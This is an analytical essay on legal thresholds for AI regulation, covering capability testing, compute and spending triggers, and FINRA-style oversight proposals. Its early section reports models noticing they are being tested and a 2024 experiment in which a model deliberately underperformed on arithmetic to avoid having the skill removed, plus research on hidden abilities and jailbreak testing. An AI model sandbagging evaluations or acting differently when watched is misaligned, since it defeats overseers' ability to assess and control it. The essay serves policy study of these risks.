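Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so their own staff may be using a dangerous model before anyone has tested it. OpenAI's rule that Critical capability requires safeguards during development is meant to address this problem, but the company can apply the rule in time only if it tests the model before training ends.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5 percent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but with 50 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. Better instructions, extra software tools and further training can improve the result again. An attacker with months to spend may find an ability that a tester missed in two weeks, so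 a low score shows only that the methods used so far did not work. Banks and regulators may disagree about what total assets mean, but the total seldom depends on how hard an accountant tries.

A more recent difficulty is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside testing group Apollo Research chose not to give a formal assessment of the model. The model had remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further work. Apollo was studying behavior, such as whether the model would deceive people, and a model can fake good behavior more easily than it can fake an ability it lacks.

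A model can hide an ability. In 2024 Apollo gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with a document stating that a score above 50 percent would lead developers to remove its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. A capability threshold in law creates a similar situation, because a high score leads to restrictions and the law is likely to be in the model's training data. Nobody has shown that a model has escaped a real threshold this way. Further training is a partial remedy. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that training on a few good examples was often enough to recover abilities that the researchers had deliberately trained models to hide.

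Tests also become outdated. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that those tests could no longer show whether it was below the next threshold. The company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. The employees probably knew the model better than anyone else, but a court or a competitor would give little weight to a survey of a regulated company's own staff.

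Developers run many of these tests themselves, and they have a strong interest in low scores. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in risk thresholds, which give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything if it stops testing once a model has failed a reasonable number of attempts.

### Outside testers, safety margins and compute

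Outside testing reduces that conflict of interest. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the release. Three days after the release, it imposed export controls. The testers and the Commerce Department may have agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about how much one narrow jailbreak mattered. A legal trigger would need to settle in advance how much such a jailbreak matters. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

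A safety margin makes it less likely that weak elicitation will leave a dangerous model without safeguards. If a score of 60 percent on some test indicates danger, and further effort by skilled testers usually raises scores by up to 15 points, a rule could require safeguards at 45 percent. Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels below its thresholds for this reason, and Anthropic applied the same idea, without a numerical margin, in its decision on Opus 4. A margin also causes more false alarms, which are tolerable if the developer only has to add a classifier but much less so if it has to shut the model down worldwide.

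Regulators can use compute to choose which models to examine, and developers can use it to decide when to test. LawAI, a legal research group, calls capability evaluations a particularly promising complement to compute thresholds, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have combined the two. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, or after six months of further training and other improvements. Under its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after a sixfold increase or three months of such progress. The time limits cover improvements that add little to total compute.

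A regulator could copy this schedule for the developers it already knows. The schedule would still miss a newcomer that had cheaply distilled a strong model. To regulate the newcomer's model, the EU would have to use its power under Annex XIII.

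## AI rules triggered by the developer and modelled on financial supervision

A law can also pick out AI developers, much as US law picks out large banks, instead of judging each model by its training compute or abilities. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), cites the threshold for banks as a precedent, stating that US banks with $250 billion or more in assets "are designated as 'systemically important' financial institutions" under the Dodd-Frank Act.

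These banks come under section 165 automatically, without being designated, while section 113 requires the Council to vote on each nonbank. An AI law modelled on section 165 would need only a numerical threshold, and a developer could dispute only whether it had reached it. Under a law modelled on section 113, an agency would have to make a finding about each developer and defend it in court, as the Council had to against MetLife.

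### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers for AI rules into four kinds and give an existing rule from another field for each.

| Kind | Example for AI | Existing rule elsewhere | Their view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplaces with 10 or fewer employees need not keep some injury records | Generic versions are generally undesirable |
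| Cost | Training compute | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of pollutants a year need a permit | Compute may work best as a first filter |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, if the tests are trustworthy |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU has stricter rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers may not know the number |

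They recommend choosing the kind that matches the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few employees, while one worried about cyberattacks could use test scores. The legislature should then ask how early a developer can know its status, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them. Many published nothing, and outsiders could not tell whether those companies were exempt or breaking the law.

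They object to developer thresholds because ordinary measures of a company are a poor guide to its AI. DeepSeek built an influential model with a small staff, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also have few employees relative to their importance. Such a threshold could also catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

This caution does not fit neatly with the bank precedent, since total assets are a property of the company. But a bank's assets are mostly loans and securities, so they measure the business the rule covers, whereas a retailer's revenue does not measure its AI research. The closest AI equivalent of a bank's assets would be something like a company's spending on AI development.

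### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed such a measure three weeks later and drafted sample text for a statute. The statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on advanced models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better would count toward the total. A carmaker's spending on driving software would probably not count. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and a legislature could choose to count only spending on compute.

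The words "plans to spend" let the law cover a new company before it has trained anything. This wording addresses one of the practical questions in the California report just as well as a compute threshold does.

Their main argument is that a developer can be dangerous in ways that examining any single model would not reveal. It might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a powerful autonomous agent with no special knowledge of pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. Kress and colleagues similarly argue that the danger a financial firm poses depends on how its businesses combine.

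Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare banks with drug companies. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can concentrate on approving the product. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because someone may discover a new jailbreak or an attack hidden in its training data long after release.

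A company-level trigger also has practical advantages. Legislators would have to update the law less often, because the group of leading developers changes more slowly than their models do. They would also not have to define when a modified model counts as a new one, since the developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its systems. And a developer would have less reason to avoid testing for those abilities than under a law that applied only once it found one.

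Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that spending is also a proxy, but argue that the law routinely uses proxies and that training compute is becoming a worse one as developers improve models in other ways. Spending should remain more reliable, because a company competing for the best model has to pay for research whichever method turns out to work. But a spending figure doesn't show what the money bought. A fixed $1 billion threshold would also become stricter every year as prices and AI budgets rose, just as the bank thresholds did.

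A developer might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators can already treat connected companies as one, using tools such as the common-control tests in banking law, and there are so few leading developers that an artificial split would be easy to spot. A company that labeled some of its research as ordinary product engineering would be harder to catch.

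The more serious objection is that a small company could build something dangerous. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 cost about $5.6 million, so $1 billion would pay for nearly 180 such runs. That figure leaves out staff and earlier experiments, which would count toward a spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the leaders, and they admit that they have no very good answer to this problem. They think the leading companies would still need rules of their own, and that a second set of rules might work for the other developers if there were only a few. Beyond that, they favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

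They also mention a compromise in which a model's training compute triggers the law but the duties cover all of the developer's risky activities. California's SB 53 came close to this later in 2025, but it also has a revenue condition.

### Anthropic's financial conditions

Anthropic (2026) published a framework for a federal law in June. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

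The spending condition closes a gap in SB 53, which exempts a well-funded start-up from its main duties until it has revenue. Counting only revenue from AI also excludes retailers that are just experimenting with the technology. For the companies it covers, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes well beyond SB 53's reporting duties by calling for independent evaluation of models and for government authority to block or deter the deployment of dangerous ones.

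In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). AI safety advocates objected that these conditions would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

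The advocates have a point about "imminent". The condition could make the government act too late, as could a rule that the Council must find distress likely before it designates a firm.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, made the opposite criticism of the bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the bill keeps the June framework's financial conditions, that is an exaggeration for now, because a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt whatever it trained. His claim is more plausible in the long run, because training to 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper every year and, if AI becomes part of most software, a medium-sized software company could one day earn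 $500 million from it.

### A FINRA for AI

Several proposals from 2026 copy a different institution from financial regulation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body funded by the industry that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises it.

Google adopted this structure in a policy paper in June 2026. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan for an industry-funded standards body with a board of independent technical experts. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, and later a condition of deploying models in the United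 States.

Days afterward, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version reprinted in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and its funding and tests were still unclear. Developers had complained that the government's treatment of Fable 5 and OpenAI's latest model was improvised, and a standing regulator would at least tell them in advance what to expect.

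Bessent also chairs the Council, which wants to designate individual firms only as a last resort. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because FINRA membership depends on dealing in securities, not on size, and most of its thousands of members are small. An AI version of FINRA would cover only the most advanced developers, so it would need a threshold that FINRA never had to choose.

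*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that membership begin with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The supervising agency could also designate companies case by case, to catch newcomers that had clearly organized their business to avoid the rules, and would eventually replace the compute threshold with a test of capability. The agency would control the threshold because members both pay the costs and vote on the rules, so established companies have a reason to set the boundary in their own favor.

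Voting also explains why Thomas wants the threshold to cover start-ups that develop new frontier models, while Ball and Ramakrishnan want to exempt small companies. Coverage under an ordinary law is only a burden, but members of a self-regulatory organization vote on its rules, so an exempt start-up would have no say in rules it might have to follow a year later.

The table applies four triggers to invented companies. For SB 53, it shows only whether the main duties apply.

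| Company | SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic | Thomas's first threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $2 billion AI research | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab that combines many smaller models: largest 8 × 10^25 FLOP, $3 billion AI revenue, $4 billion AI research | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retailer: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 billion revenue but none from AI, $600 million AI research | Yes | No | No | Yes |
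| Efficient lab: 4 × 10^24 FLOP, $50 million revenue, $200 million AI research | No | No | No | No |

All four triggers miss efficient labs, the kind of company DeepSeek made familiar. Thomas's later capability test could cover them if someone tested their models.

The rest of Thomas's design is meant to keep the industry from controlling its own regulator. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the regulator's board by two or three, as they do on FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The supervising agency could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. The Council cannot do this when an agency rejects its recommendations under section 120. Thomas rejects a multi-agency committee like the Council as cumbersome and would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,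 the Commerce Department's AI testing unit. The SEC has more experience with self-regulatory organizations but lacks the expertise to test models for cyber or biological threats.

Close supervision of so few companies is affordable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Supervising ten AI developers the same way would take 150 to 200 people. Thomas takes $1 million a year as the going rate for a good AI engineer, and at that rate the staff would cost at most about $200 million a year. Thomas would raise the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could gain influence through its payments.

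### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these plans appears to have become law by early December. Over the summer the administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization, but the order then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order would have had limited force anyway, since Thomas thinks only Congress can make membership compulsory and the organization's rules binding.

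On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audits.

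Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the outcome as a decision to stay with self-regulation, but the accord is much looser than self-regulation in the securities industry. A developer that breaks it risks embarrassment, while a brokerage firm that breaks FINRA's rules can lose its business, and the SEC can act if FINRA does not.

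### Objections to copying FINRA

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that an AI version of FINRA would stay private for long. In 1934 Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves, with the SEC to step in if needed. After gaps appeared in that system, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the SEC now reviews many of the private regulators' rules and decisions.

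The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving private parties coercive power without government supervision. In a case brought by the brokerage firm Alpine Securities, the D.C. Circuit concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would need similar review, and each added layer of review reduces the speed that was supposed to justify using a private body.

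Cato would instead charter several specialized evaluators, each answering to an agency with expertise in its field. One for cyber risks might report to the government's cybersecurity agency and another for biological risks to the health department. Decisions to block a model would stay with the government or take effect only after an agency had reviewed them.

Specialists would probably run better tests, but this design brings back a weakness of US financial regulation. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has an autonomous agent and a separate model with knowledge of pathogens. The cyber evaluator might approve the agent and the biological evaluator might decide that the other model was too weak to matter, but neither would be responsible for assessing the two together. Cato gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a coordinating role, but the Council was also meant to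 coordinate agencies.

Nguyen and colleagues support a FINRA-style body but worry about who pays for it. They compare industry funding with credit ratings before 2008, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Even under that condition, an evaluator that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Nguyen and colleagues would let the industry pay for shared testing equipment but not fund whoever decides what "safe" means. They also note that an AI evaluator would learn things FINRA never does, such as how to carry out a new kind of cyberattack, which would make it a major target for foreign spies.

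Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. This is the opposite of the lesson Cato draws from financial history. Cato's own account partly supports Steele's view, since private regulators had left gaps that led Congress to strengthen the SEC in 1975.

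### Borrowing from bank capital rules

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the Basel capital standards as its model. Macroprudential regulation aims to protect the financial system as a whole, including from risks that build up at many firms at once. The paper argues that reviewing AI models one at a time misses risks that build up in this way, and that finding a danger does not ensure that anyone acts on it. It focuses on models that developers use internally, which the public never sees.

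The proposed system has two layers. In the first, developers report dangerous abilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which passes the reports to groups that can prepare defenses. The second sets safeguards based on three measures: "effective compute-at-risk", the total hours testers have spent attacking a model, and a score for alignment robustness, or how reliably the model behaves as intended. Faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards, much as a bank with more risk-weighted assets needs more capital.

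The concern about shared risks is well founded. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which a jailbreak for one language model also worked on many others, so a single discovery could defeat several companies' safeguards in the same week. The risk resembles that of the 50 funds that all hold the same bond, and supervising only the largest developer would not remove it.

The comparison with capital is weaker. Capital absorbs losses from any cause, whereas hours of testing only make it more likely that the developer finds a flaw before release, and a company could add hours by repeating easy tests. The alignment score is even harder to rely on, because some models can now tell when they are being tested. Bank regulators also had long records of loan losses to help them set capital requirements, but AI has no comparable record of disasters. The exercises the paper outlines for trying out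 the system would be a sensible place to start, since the reporting layer could be useful even if nobody agreed on the scores.
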